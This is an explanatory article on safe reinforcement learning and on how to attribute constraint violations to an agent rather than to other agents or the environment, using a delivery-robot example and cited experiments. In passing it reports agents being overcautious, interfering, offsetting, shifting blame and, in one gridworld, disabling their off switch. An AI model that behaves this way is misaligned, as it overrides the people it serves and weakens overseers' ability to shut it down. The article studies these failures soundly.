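# Separating the harms an agent causes from those that adversaries or the environment cause

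## Constraints, violations and the three sources of harm

In safe reinforcement learning, an AI agent learns by trial and error to earn as much reward as possible within safety limits, or constraints. Designers usually write a constraint as a cap on how often or how severely a forbidden event happens. An agent that shares its surroundings with people, other machines and the weather will not cause all of these events, so the designer must also decide which ones the agent's objective should count. A violation is any event or state that the constraint forbids, whoever or whatever caused it. Attribution means deciding whether, and how much, to count a violation against a given agent.

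A delivery robot, for example, might work under the constraint "no collisions". On Monday a reckless cyclist rides into it at a crossing. On Tuesday it takes a bend slowly, skids on ice that its sensors cannot detect, and hits a bollard. On Thursday it takes the same bend too fast and hits the bollard again. The total of three collisions doesn't distinguish those caused by the cyclist and the ice from the one caused by the robot's own bad driving.

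Researchers use plain counts of this kind. *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), a collection of simulated environments for testing safe agents, includes moving objects called gremlins that can interact with the agent. *SafeDreamer* (2023), which trains agents among the same kinds of obstacle, states that the agent is penalized for contact with a gremlin. The stated rule makes no exception for cases where the gremlin ran into the agent.

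The robot is an agent, a system that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal, and its policy is the rule that determines what it does in each situation. The cyclist is another agent, with her own destination and no wish to hit anything. An adversary is an agent that seeks to bring about violations and may adapt to the robot's policy or to its owner's scoring method. An example is a teenager who has noticed that the robot stops for anything on wheels and rolls a skateboard at it to make it crash. The environment is everything outside the agents that affects outcomes without pursuing a goal, such as ice, a failing sensor or chance. Harm can come from the robot, other agents (hostile or not) and the environment, and often comes from several of them at once.

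### The constraint and its price

The usual mathematical model of an agent's task is the Markov decision process. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2025) defines it by a set of states, a set of actions, a reward r(s, a) for taking action a in state s, a probability P(s′ | s, a) that the next state is s′, and a discount factor γ that makes later rewards count for less. A policy π gives the probability of each action in each state. Its expected total reward is J(π) = E[Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ)], and ordinary reinforcement learning looks for the policy that maximizes J(π).

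The constrained version adds a cost c(s, a), for instance 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise, and a limit d. The task becomes:

maximize J(π) subject to J_c(π) = E[Σ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ)] ≤ d.

Some stricter variants allow no violation at any step, and *Do No Harm* (Vaskov, Schwarting and Baker, 2024) limits the cost at the worst moment of a run instead of the total over the run. None of these variants changes who is assigned the cost. The single term P covers everything the robot does not choose, including both the cyclist's swerve and the ice, and a collision adds the same cost whichever of them produced it. Models with several agents partly separate these causes. In the constrained Markov game that Ji and colleagues describe, each agent has its own policy and its own costs, which depend on the shared state and that agent's own action. But a collision is a feature of the shared state, so the cyclist's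 swerve can still add to the robot's costs.

A common way to solve the constrained problem, as *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* (2026) describes it, is to train the agent on reward minus λ times cost while adjusting λ along the way. The number λ is a Lagrange multiplier, and Kushwaha and colleagues read it as the price of a violation. After each round of training the algorithm applies the update

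λ ← λ + α (J_c(π) − d),

where α is a step size and λ never falls below zero. The price goes up while the agent exceeds the limit and comes down when there is slack.

Some invented numbers show what this does to the robot. Suppose that in every thousand deliveries cyclists cause four collisions, ice causes three, and cutting the corner causes five. The limit is eight. Cutting the corner saves time worth 0.05 units of reward per delivery and adds 0.005 expected collisions, so it pays as long as λ is below 10. At first the price is zero, the robot always cuts the corner, and it has twelve collisions per thousand. With α = 100 the price rises by 0.4 a round and passes 10 after about 25 rounds. The robot then slows down, collisions fall to seven, and the price begins to slip back. The best policy under the limit mixes the two: the robot cuts the corner on one delivery in five, which brings the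 total to exactly eight. (Kushwaha and colleagues note that the solution of a constrained problem may need to randomize in this way.)

The limit applies to the total harm from all three sources. If the city built a cycle lane and the cyclists' four collisions disappeared, the robot could cut the corner every time and still comply. If cyclists instead caused nine collisions per thousand, the penalty would keep rising without bound, whatever the robot did.

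### What would have happened otherwise

To separate Monday from Thursday, we need a model in which we can change the robot's action and leave everything else as it was. A structural causal model allows this. It is a list of equations, each of which gives the value of one quantity of interest from the values of others. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, call a variable endogenous if the equations determine its value and exogenous if factors outside the model do. The exogenous variables represent the hidden circumstances, such as "the local weather" in Balke and Pearl's *Counterfactuals and Policy Analysis in Structural Models* (2013). All the chance in the model comes from a probability distribution over these circumstances, and their values determine the values of all the other variables.

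Vaskov and colleagues replace the transition probability P with an equation, sₜ₊₁ = f(sₜ, aₜ, ξₜ), in which ξₜ stands for the hidden circumstances at time t. Any Markov decision process can be written this way. The equation has separate inputs for the action and the rest of the world, whose effects P combines.

A counterfactual query asks what the outcome would have been, in the circumstances that actually held, if the agent had acted differently. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), by Moritz Hardt and Benjamin Recht, defines the answer by a procedure of three steps:

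1. Abduction: infer the hidden circumstances from what one observed.
2. Action: replace the equation for the agent's action with the alternative action.
3. Prediction: recompute the outcome with the inferred circumstances.

In Thursday's collision, the robot took the bend fast and hit the bollard. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the bend has ice with probability 0.1 and loose grit with probability 0.3, independently, and that the robot can detect neither. At high speed it hits the bollard if there is ice or grit, and at low speed only if there is ice. Would it have hit the bollard at low speed?

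The first step, abduction, updates the probability of ice given the collision. The chance of a collision at high speed was 1 − 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.37, and ice always produces one, so the collision raises the probability of ice from 0.1 to 0.1/0.37, or about 0.27. The next step sets the speed to low. At low speed only ice causes a collision, so the robot would still have hit the bollard with probability 0.27, and slowing down would have prevented the collision with probability 0.73. Skipping abduction would give 0.9 instead of 0.73. That is the probability that a slow pass in general avoids a collision, but it is too high for Thursday's pass because the collision makes ice more likely.

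The same equations give a different result for Tuesday. The robot was going slowly, and only ice can explain a collision at low speed, so the probability of ice becomes 1. With ice on the bend, the robot hits the bollard at either speed, so its choice of speed made no difference.

The cyclist is harder to model because she can react. In *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) apply the three steps to a recorded drive and let the other road users move exactly as they did in the recording, so a car that came out of a side street still comes out. A system that predicts only from the moments before the car appeared may produce a plausible future without the car, which doesn't answer a question about this particular drive. They limit the method to roughly the first second after the change of action, because drivers need about that long to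 perceive something and respond. Over a longer period, replaying Monday's cyclist on her recorded path would assume that she would have ignored a robot that braked, so the model needs an equation for how she rides.

The main weakness of counterfactual queries is how much they depend on the model. Hardt and Recht warn in their textbook that two models can agree about the effect of every intervention and still disagree about counterfactuals. Suppose the robot hits an automatic gate on half its passes, at high and low speed alike. In one model, the gate jams half the time, and speed never matters. In another, the gate swings, so that on half the passes it would hit only a fast robot and on the other half only a slow one. Trials that recorded only speed and collisions would give the same frequencies in both cases. Yet after a collision at high speed, the first model implies that slowing down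 would have made no difference, and the second implies that it would have prevented the collision. More such trials could not show which model is right, but a record of the gate's position could. Balke and Pearl list determining liability among the uses of counterfactuals, and in a liability dispute the two sides could present different models that both fit the trials.

### States from which no action helps

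A state can violate no constraint even though a violation has become unavoidable. For example, the robot might be moving at 3 meters per second down an alley too narrow to turn in, 4 meters from the wall at the end. On dry ground it can brake at 3 meters per second squared and stop within 1.5 meters. On ice it can brake at only 0.5 meters per second squared and needs 9 meters to stop, so it can't avoid a collision, even though none has happened yet.

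The viability kernel is the set of states from which some course of action still avoids a violation. *Viability of Future Actions* (Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues, 2025) calls the states outside it unviable. *A Learnable Safety Measure* (Heim, von Rohr and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the idea with a hovering spaceship that has five possible states, where gravity pulls harder near the ground and state 5 is a crash. In state 4, no available thrust can prevent a crash, so the kernel consists of states 1, 2 and 3. In state 3, only one action keeps the ship from ever crashing.

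Definitions of viability differ in how they handle chance and opponents. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) counts a state as viable if some policy stays safe with high probability over a limited stretch of time. *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) requires a policy that avoids failure forever under any adversarial disturbance. Vaskov and colleagues require only that, for every way the uncertainty could turn out, some sequence of actions avoids a violation, and the sequence may differ from case to case. The difference between the last two definitions affects attribution. Suppose the alley forks, the robot is going too fast to stop before the fork, and one branch has invisible ice. One branch is safe wherever the ice lies, so the robot is inside the kernel as Vaskov and colleagues define it. But the robot can't see which branch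 that is, so no single policy is safe in both cases and the robot is outside the kernel of *A Unified Bellman Operator*. Someone who uses Vaskov and colleagues' definition will call a crash here avoidable, even though the robot could have avoided it only by knowing in advance where the ice was.

In research on robust safety, an "adversary" can be part of the environment. Massiani and colleagues note that researchers commonly model robust safety as a two-player game between the agent and an adversary that controls, for example, the disturbances. That adversary may just be wind, assumed to gust in the worst possible way for the agent. The skateboarding teenager, unlike the wind, can learn.

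How the robot left the kernel matters as much as whether it is outside. Vaskov and colleagues point out that "uncontrollable forces or bad actors" can push an agent out, and they base their constraint on counterfactual harm, described in a later section, on this possibility. The robot can also drive itself out. An investigator who looked only at the last second before impact would correctly find that no action in that second would have helped, but would miss the decision three seconds earlier to enter the alley at full speed.

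### Cause, responsibility and blame

Everyday speech uses "cause" and "responsibility" almost interchangeably, but an objective that confuses them will count the wrong things. In *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014), an event typically either is a cause of another or is not, while responsibility comes in degrees. Someone who votes for the winner of an 11–0 election is a cause of the victory under the definition Chockler and Halpern use, but bears less responsibility for it than someone who votes for the winner of a 6–5 election, where every winning vote was decisive.

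Blame depends on what the agent knew. Chockler and Halpern define an agent's degree of blame as its expected degree of responsibility over the situations it considers possible before it acts. In their example, a firing squad of ten marksmen kills a prisoner. One marksman has live bullets, the rest have blanks, and none of them knows who has the live bullets. The marksman with the live bullets has responsibility 1 for the death and the others have 0, but each has blame 1/10.

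On this account, the robot's decision to set out on Tuesday morning was a cause of the collision, because there would have been no collision if it had stayed in the depot. Its speed on the bend made no difference. (A later section discusses how to choose the alternative to compare with.) If the robot put the chance of ice on its route at 2 percent, and setting out leads to a collision exactly when there is ice, then its responsibility is 1, because there was ice, and its blame is 0.02.

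Now suppose the robot had a thermometer reading four degrees below zero, and a competent forecast from that reading would have put the chance of ice at 40 percent. Its blame is 0.4 if we judge it by what it should have known. Chockler and Halpern make the same point with a doctor who prescribes a drug without knowing it is dangerous for people with high blood pressure. The doctor's blame is zero if we go by the doctor's actual beliefs, but a lawyer would argue that the side effect was in the literature and the doctor should have checked. They add that legal theories have variously based blame on what a person believed beforehand, ought to have believed, or believes after the event.

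The expected cost in a constrained decision process averages over how often ice occurs, whether or not the robot could have known about it, and counts in full the collisions that the robot did nothing to cause. It therefore doesn't measure cause, responsibility or blame. A designer who wants the objective to reflect any of these has to build that in. Blame requires the most, because the designer must supply both a record of what the robot believed and a standard for what it should have believed.

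Moral responsibility is a separate question, which Chockler and Halpern deliberately leave out because it also depends on intentions and on what else the agent could have done. Mu and Najib (2026) also set it aside in *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems*, describing it as a very complex area without clear consensus. A degree of responsibility of 1 for the dented bollard means that the collision depended on what the robot did. It does not establish whether the robot, or the company that sent it out on a freezing morning, did wrong.

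## Deciding whether the agent should answer for every violation

A designer can leave the constraint as it is, so that every violation counts against the agent. This has advantages, and a designer who separates violations by cause gives up some of them.

### The case for counting everything

A plain count requires only a sensor that detects collisions. The designer doesn't have to model how cyclists ride or where ice forms, and so can't get that model wrong. In the automatic gate example, two models that fitted the same trials gave different answers about whether slowing down would have prevented a collision, but the count is the same under both.

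Counting everything also leaves no excuses. If the objective forgives collisions that cyclists cause, the robot gains whenever the record shows a cyclist at fault, and training may find ways to bring that about. (A later section deals with this kind of blame shifting.)

Penalizing the robot for every collision also rewards it for preventing harm that others start. In the earlier example, cyclists caused four collisions per thousand deliveries. Suppose that ringing a bell at crossings would prevent three of the four but reduce reward by 0.01 per delivery because of lost time. If every collision carries a penalty of λ, ringing the bell is worthwhile when 0.003λ exceeds 0.01, or when λ is above about 3.3. If the objective leaves out collisions that cyclists start, ringing the bell is never worthwhile. Another rule could penalize the robot for the three collisions it could have prevented, but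 the designer would then need a model of how cyclists react to bells.

Legal economists have studied a similar choice. Under strict liability, people who injure someone pay for the loss however careful they were, while under negligence they pay only if they took less than due care. *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (Shavell, 1980) compares the incentives these rules create. Its case for strict liability depends on the level of activity, such as how much someone drives rather than how carefully. Under negligence, careful drivers owe nothing, so they have no reason to consider the risk that an unnecessary trip poses to pedestrians. Under strict liability, they weigh each trip against the accidents it may cause.

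In the model, x is the injurer's care, y is the level of activity, a(x, y) is the benefit to the injurer, and l(x) is the expected loss per unit of activity. Social welfare is

W = a(x, y) − y · l(x).

Under strict liability the injurer maximizes this expression. Under negligence the injurer takes due care and then chooses y to maximize a(x, y) alone, which makes y too high. Suppose a robot's successive deliveries in an evening are worth 10, 8, 6, 4 and 2, and each adds 5 in expected accident losses even at a careful speed. Under strict liability the owner sends it out three times, for a net benefit of 5 + 3 + 1 = 9. Under negligence the owner sends it out five times, and the net benefit falls to 5 because the last two trips each add more in expected losses than they are worth.

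Shavell adds that the same problem affects anything the standard of care leaves out, such as a firm's research into safety technology. A rule that sets the robot's speed on bends also has this problem, because the robot can obey it and still make too many trips.

When the victims' behavior also affects the risk, Shavell proves that no liability rule based on losses and care can lead both sides to the right level of activity. Each side would have to bear the whole loss to choose that level, but a liability payment only moves the loss from one side to the other. A training penalty doesn't have to be transferred between the sides, so a designer who trains two robots can penalize each of them for the full loss from a collision.

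In Shavell's model, losses are proportional to the injurer's activity, so an injurer who does nothing causes none, and Shavell explicitly sets aside causal reasons for limiting liability. The argument therefore supports holding the robot responsible for collisions that happen because it is out on the street, even if a careless cyclist was also involved, but not for harm that would have happened even if it had stayed in the depot.

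### A price that never stops rising

As the previous section noted, the multiplier that penalizes violations grows without bound when outside causes alone exceed the limit. Suppose the designer allows 0.01 violations per run, but other agents and the environment cause 0.05 whatever the robot does. The multiplier then rises by at least α(0.05 − 0.01) = 0.04α in every round. With α = 100, as before, that is at least 4 per round, so the multiplier reaches at least 400 after 100 rounds and 4,000 after 1,000.

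If the robot's task is worth 10 and the penalty for a violation is 4,000, the robot does better to abandon the task whenever this lowers the probability of a violation by more than 10/4,000, or 0.0025. After ten thousand rounds, when the penalty has risen to 40,000, a reduction of 0.00025 is enough. The task reward then matters only in a choice between policies with nearly identical violation rates.

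Even there its influence is weak, because training has to estimate violation rates from samples. With 1,000 runs per round, an estimate of a rate of 0.05 has a standard error of about 0.007. A multiplier of 4,000 makes that error about 28 units, nearly three times the value of the task. Vaskov and colleagues warn of this outcome, writing that penalties for unavoidable violations make the multipliers "increase indefinitely and destabilize learning".

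There are ways to keep the plain count and avoid the runaway price, but each has a drawback:

- **Raise the limit to 0.06.** This works if the designer knows the unavoidable rate and the rate stays the same. If other people become more careful, the robot can use up the slack.
- **Cap the price.** Zheng, Singh and Mangharam (2026), in *SafeDiSTL*, a method for training teams of agents, keep the multiplier below a fixed maximum and describe this as a practical choice, not an exact solution. In the example the price would rise to the cap and stay there. The cap would then be the real price of a violation, and the limit of 0.01 would have no further effect.
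- **Start training only in states where the agent can still avoid a violation.** Vaskov and colleagues object that the agent may then rarely visit some edges of the viability kernel and behave unsafely when it reaches them. If outside forces can push the agent out of the kernel, there may be no safe set of starting states.

### When staying home is overcaution

Counting everything can also distort choices at a fixed price. Suppose a task is worth 10 and a violation costs 500. If the robot goes out, there is a probability of 0.01 that it causes a violation and a probability of 0.04 that others do. (For simplicity, at most one violation can happen.) Staying home scores zero. The value of going out is then:

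- counting every violation: 10 − 0.05 × 500 = −15
- counting only the robot's own part: 10 − 0.01 × 500 = +5

The robot stays home under the first rule and goes out under the second. Which is better depends on what happens to the other 0.04 when it stays home.

Suppose the constraint forbids injuries at a crossing on the robot's route, and the 0.04 comes from cars that would hit pedestrians there anyway. Staying home prevents only the robot's own 0.01. This is overcautious, because it saves 5 in expected harm but gives up a task worth 10. If the 0.04 instead comes from cyclists who ride into the robot, staying home prevents all of the harm. The robot should then stay home, since doing so saves 25 and gives up only 10. Under the rule that counts only the robot's own 0.01, it would go out anyway, at a net loss of 15.

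In mixed cases, let f be the fraction of the others' violations that would have happened without the robot. The true value of going out is

10 − 500 × (0.01 + 0.04 × (1 − f)) = 20f − 15.

This is positive when f is above three quarters. So a robot that refuses to work when the penalty for others' violations is high is not necessarily overcautious. To judge whether it is, an evaluator also needs an estimate of f, for instance from records of the crossing on days when no robot was there.

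The robot in the first case stays in the depot because the objective counts injuries at the crossing only on days when the robot goes out. If the objective counted them every day, staying in would score −20 and going out −15, so the robot would go out. Harm that the agent can't affect lowers the score of every option by the same amount, so it doesn't change which option is best. Penalizing every violation by a fixed amount causes overcaution only if the agent can avoid some of the penalties by withdrawing. However, a robot penalized for every injury at the crossing also has a reason to keep cars away from the crossing. The next section discusses this kind of interference.

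A designer who wants to count only the robot's share of the violations doesn't always have to identify what caused each one. Shavell (1983), in *Uncertainty Over Causation and The Determination of Civil Liability*, considers cases where nobody can tell whether a party or natural "background" factors caused a harm. Shavell concludes that liability in proportion to the probability of causation leads to socially ideal behavior. In the example, the robot causes one violation in five, so the designer would charge it 100 for each violation instead of 500. The expected charge is 0.05 × 100 = 5, the same as if the designer had identified every cause correctly. A rule that charged the robot only when it was more likely than not to be the cause would never charge it.

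The robot's share has to be recalculated when its behavior changes. Suppose the robot becomes careless and its own violation probability doubles to 0.02. Its share rises to one third, and the expected charge doubles from 5 to 0.06 × 500/3 = 10, as it should. With the share fixed at one fifth, the charge would rise only to 6, and the robot would be charged for only a fifth of the extra harm.

### Paying an agent for luck

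Economists have asked a related question about wages: when should a worker's pay depend on outcomes that the worker doesn't fully control? Holmstrom (1979), in *Moral hazard and observability*, studies an employer who sees an outcome x but not the effort a that went into it. Chance also affects x. Suppose that both sides can observe a further signal y, such as a report on why a machine broke down. Basing pay on y as well can make both sides better off if and only if y carries information about effort that x alone doesn't. In mathematical terms, y is useless exactly when the joint density of the two has the form

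f(x, y; a) = g(x, y) · h(x, a),

so that once the employer knows x, y gives no further help in estimating a.

One of the examples is a repairman whose effort determines how long a machine is likely to run. The machine can also fail because of a component that the repairman doesn't control. If it fails after time x, the best contract pays

[k + m(x − a)/a²]² if the repairman's own component failed, and

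[k + mx/a²]² if the other one did,

where k and m are constants and a is both the effort and the expected life of the repairman's component. For the same running time, the repairman earns more if the failure was outside their control. But pay still rises with x in both cases, since a long run before an outside failure is also evidence of good work. The cause changes how the outcome counts without making the outcome irrelevant. In another of Holmstrom's examples, a natural disaster destroys a crop. The harvest then carries no information about effort, so the farm workers should not answer for the loss beyond their normal share of the risk.

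By the same reasoning, once we know there was a collision, a record that the cyclist ran a red light is useful if it helps to tell good driving from bad. Such records cost money, and Holmstrom points out that an employer can save by investigating only after bad outcomes, or at random. A robot's owner could look for causes only after a collision.

Holmstrom assumes that the worker dislikes risk, which makes pay that depends on luck costly, and notes that the problem can be avoided if the worker is neutral toward risk. An agent trained to maximize expected reward is neutral toward risk by construction, so it doesn't have to be compensated for bad luck in its penalties.

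Counting violations that others cause does make learning slower. Suppose a new policy halves the robot's own violation rate, from 0.01 to 0.005, while others still cause violations at a rate of 0.04. Detecting the improvement in the total count takes about six times as many runs as detecting it in the robot's own count. The extra runs may be a minor nuisance in a fast simulator but a serious expense on real streets. The economic result has a similar qualification. Chaigneau, Edmans and Gottlieb find that the gains from more precise measures of performance can fall toward zero, which could justify some pay for luck.

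### Experiments on merging traffic

*CARGO* (Teng, Li and Huang, 2026) tests what happens when all agents are pushed equally to drive more safely. In its simulation, the learning agents are automated cars that share a 520-meter road with simulated human drivers. The road has a ramp, and cars on the ramp have to merge. At each step, an agent can change lanes, speed up, slow down or keep its speed.

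CARGO defines a car's responsibility as the risk it added compared with a safer way of driving. The calculation has four steps:

1. For each action the car could take, a learned model generates eight possible short futures for the car and for each of the other agents.
2. A second model predicts the safety cost of each future. The average of the worst two out of eight is the action's tail risk, ρ(a).
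3. The car's current policy π gives a safer reference policy, which takes each action with probability proportional to π(a) · exp(−ρ(a)).
4. The car's responsibility is the tail risk of its actual action minus the expected tail risk under the reference policy, with negative values counted as zero. CARGO weights the result by the car's estimated influence on each agent affected and averages it over the run.

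Suppose a car speeds up or slows down with equal probability, and the tail risk is 3 if it speeds up and 1 if it slows down. The reference policy speeds up with probability 0.12, so its expected risk is about 1.24. If the car speeds up, its responsibility is 3 − 1.24 = 1.76. If it slows down, its responsibility is zero. Suppose instead that a human driver swerves and the risk is 5 whatever the car does. The reference risk is then also 5, so the car has no responsibility for it.

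These numbers affect training only when a proposed new policy would break the safety limits. CARGO then looks for a nearby policy that meets the limits and lowers each car's predicted risk by a required amount. Cars with more responsibility must make larger reductions, up to a cap that depends on how far one update can change the policy.

Teng and colleagues ran an ablation, an experiment that removes or replaces part of a system, to find out what the attribution contributes. One variant assigned the same responsibility to every car, and another dropped both the attribution and the corrections. Success means all the ramp vehicles merged and nobody crashed.

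| Traffic | Corrections | Success (%) | Runs with a crash (%) | Mean speed (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | By responsibility | 88.00 | 2.00 | 24.85 |
| Low | Uniform | 59.33 | 7.00 | 16.17 |
| Low | None | 86.00 | 7.67 | 23.00 |
| Medium | By responsibility | 50.67 | 2.67 | 22.83 |
| Medium | Uniform | 49.67 | 5.33 | 16.73 |
| Medium | None | 44.33 | 6.67 | 18.96 |
| High | By responsibility | 31.00 | 4.67 | 21.97 |
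| High | Uniform | 13.00 | 6.67 | 13.90 |
| High | None | 11.00 | 14.33 | 17.44 |

In dense traffic, uniform corrections cut the mean speed from 21.97 to 13.90 meters per second and the success rate from 31% to 13%. Crashes rose from 4.67% to 6.67%, but results varied enough between repetitions that this increase could be chance. It is safer to conclude that the vehicles slowed down without crashing less, which fits the definition of overcaution. About 80% of runs with uniform corrections ended without a crash but with at least one vehicle still not merged, compared with 64% when corrections depended on responsibility.

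In medium traffic, success hardly changed, although the cars again drove much more slowly. In light traffic, uniform corrections were worse than none, because crashes were about as frequent and success was 27 percentage points lower. In dense traffic, they halved crashes compared with no corrections. So uniform corrections can make a team safer, but compared with targeted corrections, they slowed the cars more here and never led to fewer crashes.

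The evidence comes from one simulator, with three training repetitions and 300 test runs for each density. The simulated human drivers follow standard formulas with 5% random variation, and the responsibility scores depend on the accuracy of learned models. More importantly, the uniform-responsibility ablation doesn't compare an agent that answers for every violation with one that answers only for its own part. In all the variants, each car's safety cost includes its collisions and dangerous approaches from in front or behind, whoever caused them. The ablation changes how the required improvements are divided among the cars.

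### Experiments on teams with a shared constraint

Zheng and colleagues, whose method the CARGO paper cites, more directly compare dividing a cost equally with dividing it by attribution. In one of their tasks, three simulated robots push a package past obstacles to a goal, and the package must keep a minimum distance from each obstacle. The cost of a run is the package's deepest intrusion into that distance. Each time the intrusion reaches a new maximum, the method divides the increase among the robots. A robot's share depends on how strongly a small change in its action at that moment would have affected the safety margin over the whole run. The shares add up to the full cost.

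They trained this version and four versions with equal shares, six times each. With one obstacle, the attributed version reached the goal without a violation in 35.6% of test runs, compared with 0.0% to 5.6% for the equal-share versions. The equal-share teams kept their distance in 58% to 75% of runs, but none delivered the package in more than 8.4%. Zheng and colleagues explain that one robot may need to push sideways to get around an obstacle while the others keep pushing forward, and that an equal penalty discourages all three.

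Attribution didn't help everywhere. With three obstacles, the attributed version kept its distance in only 17.4% of runs, compared with 50% to 71% for equal shares. Its safe delivery rate was higher, but still only 3.5%, compared with at most 0.6% for equal shares. In a traffic task where six regions controlled how many vehicles they let into a shared center, the best equal-share version that kept congestion low completed 79% as many trips as a policy with no constraint, while the attributed version completed 71%. Both kept the center below its limit almost all the time. Equal shares may work well there because all six regions feed the same center, so their true influence on it is similar.

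The shares measure the size of a robot's influence but not its direction. A robot that pushes the package away from an obstacle can receive as large a share as one that pushes it closer. Because the shares add up to the full cost, the robots are also held responsible for any part of it that was due to chance.

Both systems still count total harm. Zheng and colleagues train the individual agents on their shares but adjust the multiplier using the total, and CARGO limits the total harm counted for each car, so a team can't meet its limit just by assigning the harm differently. Because the total still counts, dividing the harm doesn't stop the multiplier from growing out of control. In SafeDiSTL, if harm from outside causes alone exceeds the limit, the multiplier still climbs until it reaches the cap.

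## Choosing what the agent's conduct is compared with

Judging whether the robot made things worse requires a baseline, which is an alternative way for the agent to behave, together with the events that would have followed. To specify the baseline, we have to choose what the agent does instead and what everyone else then does. In Thursday's collision, the natural alternative was to take the bend slowly, and nobody else was there to react. In other cases both choices are open, and either can determine whether a violation counts against the agent.

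The first choice includes when the alternative conduct begins. "Stay in the depot" changes the robot's conduct from the morning on, while "brake now" changes only the last second. Several of the baselines below differ mainly in this starting point.

Much of the research on this choice concerns side effects, the changes an agent makes to its surroundings that its task doesn't require. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, subtract a penalty from the agent's reward at each step, so that it receives

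r(sₜ, aₜ) − β · d(sₜ₊₁; s′ₜ₊₁).

Here s′ is the baseline state, d measures how far the actual state deviates from it, and β sets the weight of the penalty. The penalty covers every kind of change, but a designer who compares violations also has to choose s′.

### The starting state

The simplest baseline is the state of the world when the agent started. Every change since then counts as the agent's effect, whoever or whatever caused it. If there were no violations at the start, this means counting every violation as the agent's.

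Krakovna and colleagues test this baseline in a gridworld, a small simulated world made of squares. The gridworld represents a conveyor-belt sushi restaurant. A dish of sushi moves one square along the belt each time the agent acts, and a hungry diner eats the sushi if it reaches the end. The agent gets a reward of 50 for reaching a goal square, and it can get there in the same number of steps whether or not it knocks the sushi off the belt on the way.

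Their preferred measure of deviation is relative reachability. Let R(x; y) be 1 if the agent can certainly get from state x to state y and 0 if it can't. (A discounted version also gives lower values to states that take longer to reach.) The penalty is the average loss of reachability over all states S:

d(sₜ; s′ₜ) = (1/|S|) Σₛ max(R(s′ₜ; s) − R(sₜ; s), 0).

Suppose, to simplify, that there are only three states: the sushi is on the belt, off the belt, or eaten. While the sushi exists, the agent can bring about any of the three, by moving it or by letting it travel. Once the diner has eaten it, only "eaten" can be reached. If the agent's conduct is compared with the starting state, its penalty is (1 + 1 + 0)/3 = 2/3 when the diner eats the sushi and zero when the agent takes it off the belt. The agent therefore takes the diner's food away, which Krakovna and colleagues call interference.

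The trained agents did the same. On a scale where 1 is the best performance and 0 means interference, agents with this penalty and this baseline scored 0, while an agent with no penalty scored 0.8. A cruder measure, based only on whether the agent can still return to the baseline state, didn't cause interference, but that was because the agent could never restore the starting state, so the penalty was at its maximum whatever the agent did. The cruder measure failed in another gridworld, where a box blocked the agent's way. It gave no larger penalty for pushing the box into a corner, where it stays permanently, than for pushing it somewhere recoverable. Relative reachability penalized the corner more because pushing the box there puts more states out of reach.

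A later paper, *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020), describes a test that designers can use to check whether a safety objective gives an agent an incentive to interfere. The test sets the task reward to zero and keeps the objective's other terms. If some policy then scores higher than the baseline policy, the agent has an incentive to interfere. For example, a delivery robot has such an incentive if it earns nothing for deliveries but still scores higher by going out and blocking traffic at the crossing.

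### Never having acted

A second baseline is the state the world would be in now if the agent had done nothing from the start. The diner would have eaten the sushi anyway, so the meal no longer counts as the agent's effect. In the three-state example, the baseline state becomes "eaten", and the agent isn't penalized for letting the diner eat. With every penalty that Krakovna and colleagues combined with this baseline in 2018, the agent came close to the best score in the sushi world.

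The 2020 experiments compared the same agent with and without such a baseline. The agent received a bonus for remaining able to complete randomly chosen future tasks, some of which involved the sushi. It interfered in every run without the baseline and in none with it. When a neural network estimated the bonus, the agent interfered an average of 0.64 times per run without the baseline and 0.05 times with it.

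Under this baseline, the delivery robot is responsible for every harm that would not have happened without it, including the collision with the cyclist and the one on the ice, but not for injuries that cars would have caused at the crossing anyway.

Here the agent has a bad incentive to offset, which means undoing a good result to bring the world back to the baseline. In another gridworld, the belt carries a vase that breaks if it reaches the end, and the agent gets a reward of 50 for taking it off. In the baseline, the agent does nothing and the vase breaks. Suppose the penalty counts every difference in reachability, gains as well as losses, and β is 1. An intact vase leaves all three states reachable, compared with one in the baseline, so the penalty is 2/3 per step. With 15 steps left, the penalty for leaving the vase intact adds up to 10. The agent can avoid much of this by putting the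 vase back on the belt and letting it break, and it still keeps the reward of 50.

Agents trained with penalties of this kind did put the vase back. Counting only losses, without discounting, prevented this, because taking the vase off the belt removes no options. But in another test, where agents could disable their off switch, those trained with this baseline and the loss-only versions of relative reachability did so. This is probably because an agent that stays on can reach more states than one that has been switched off, so disabling the switch counts only as a gain, which these versions don't penalize. Counterfactual harm also counts only losses, since it treats improvements as zero.

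### Doing nothing from this step on

The stepwise inaction baseline keeps everything the agent did up to the previous step and replaces only its latest action with doing nothing. The agent is penalized for each action once, when it takes it, so breaking the vase later doesn't cancel an earlier penalty. In all three gridworlds, an agent using relative reachability with this baseline avoided interference, offsetting and pushing the box into a corner.

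Comparing only present states would miss delayed harm. If the agent drops a vase from a tall building, the vase is still intact a moment later, and by the time it lands, it would break even if the agent did nothing. The usual remedy is to compare two projected futures, one after the action and one after inaction.

Even with projected futures, comparing the agent's conduct with this baseline leaves out harm that inaction would have let happen. Krakovna and colleagues (2018) give the example of a car on a winding road, where doing nothing at any moment leads to a crash. An agent that spills coffee in the car receives no penalty, because the car crashes in the baseline.

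The 2020 paper describes the same gap in a more ordinary case. An agent has to open the front door to go to the store, and if it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over and break a vase. Opening the door incurs a penalty for the predicted breakage, whether or not the agent closes the door behind it. Once the agent is outside, doing nothing means leaving the door open, so the baseline includes the broken vase and closing the door doesn't reduce the penalty. If the baseline is instead that the agent never acted, it includes an intact vase, and the agent has a reason to close the door.

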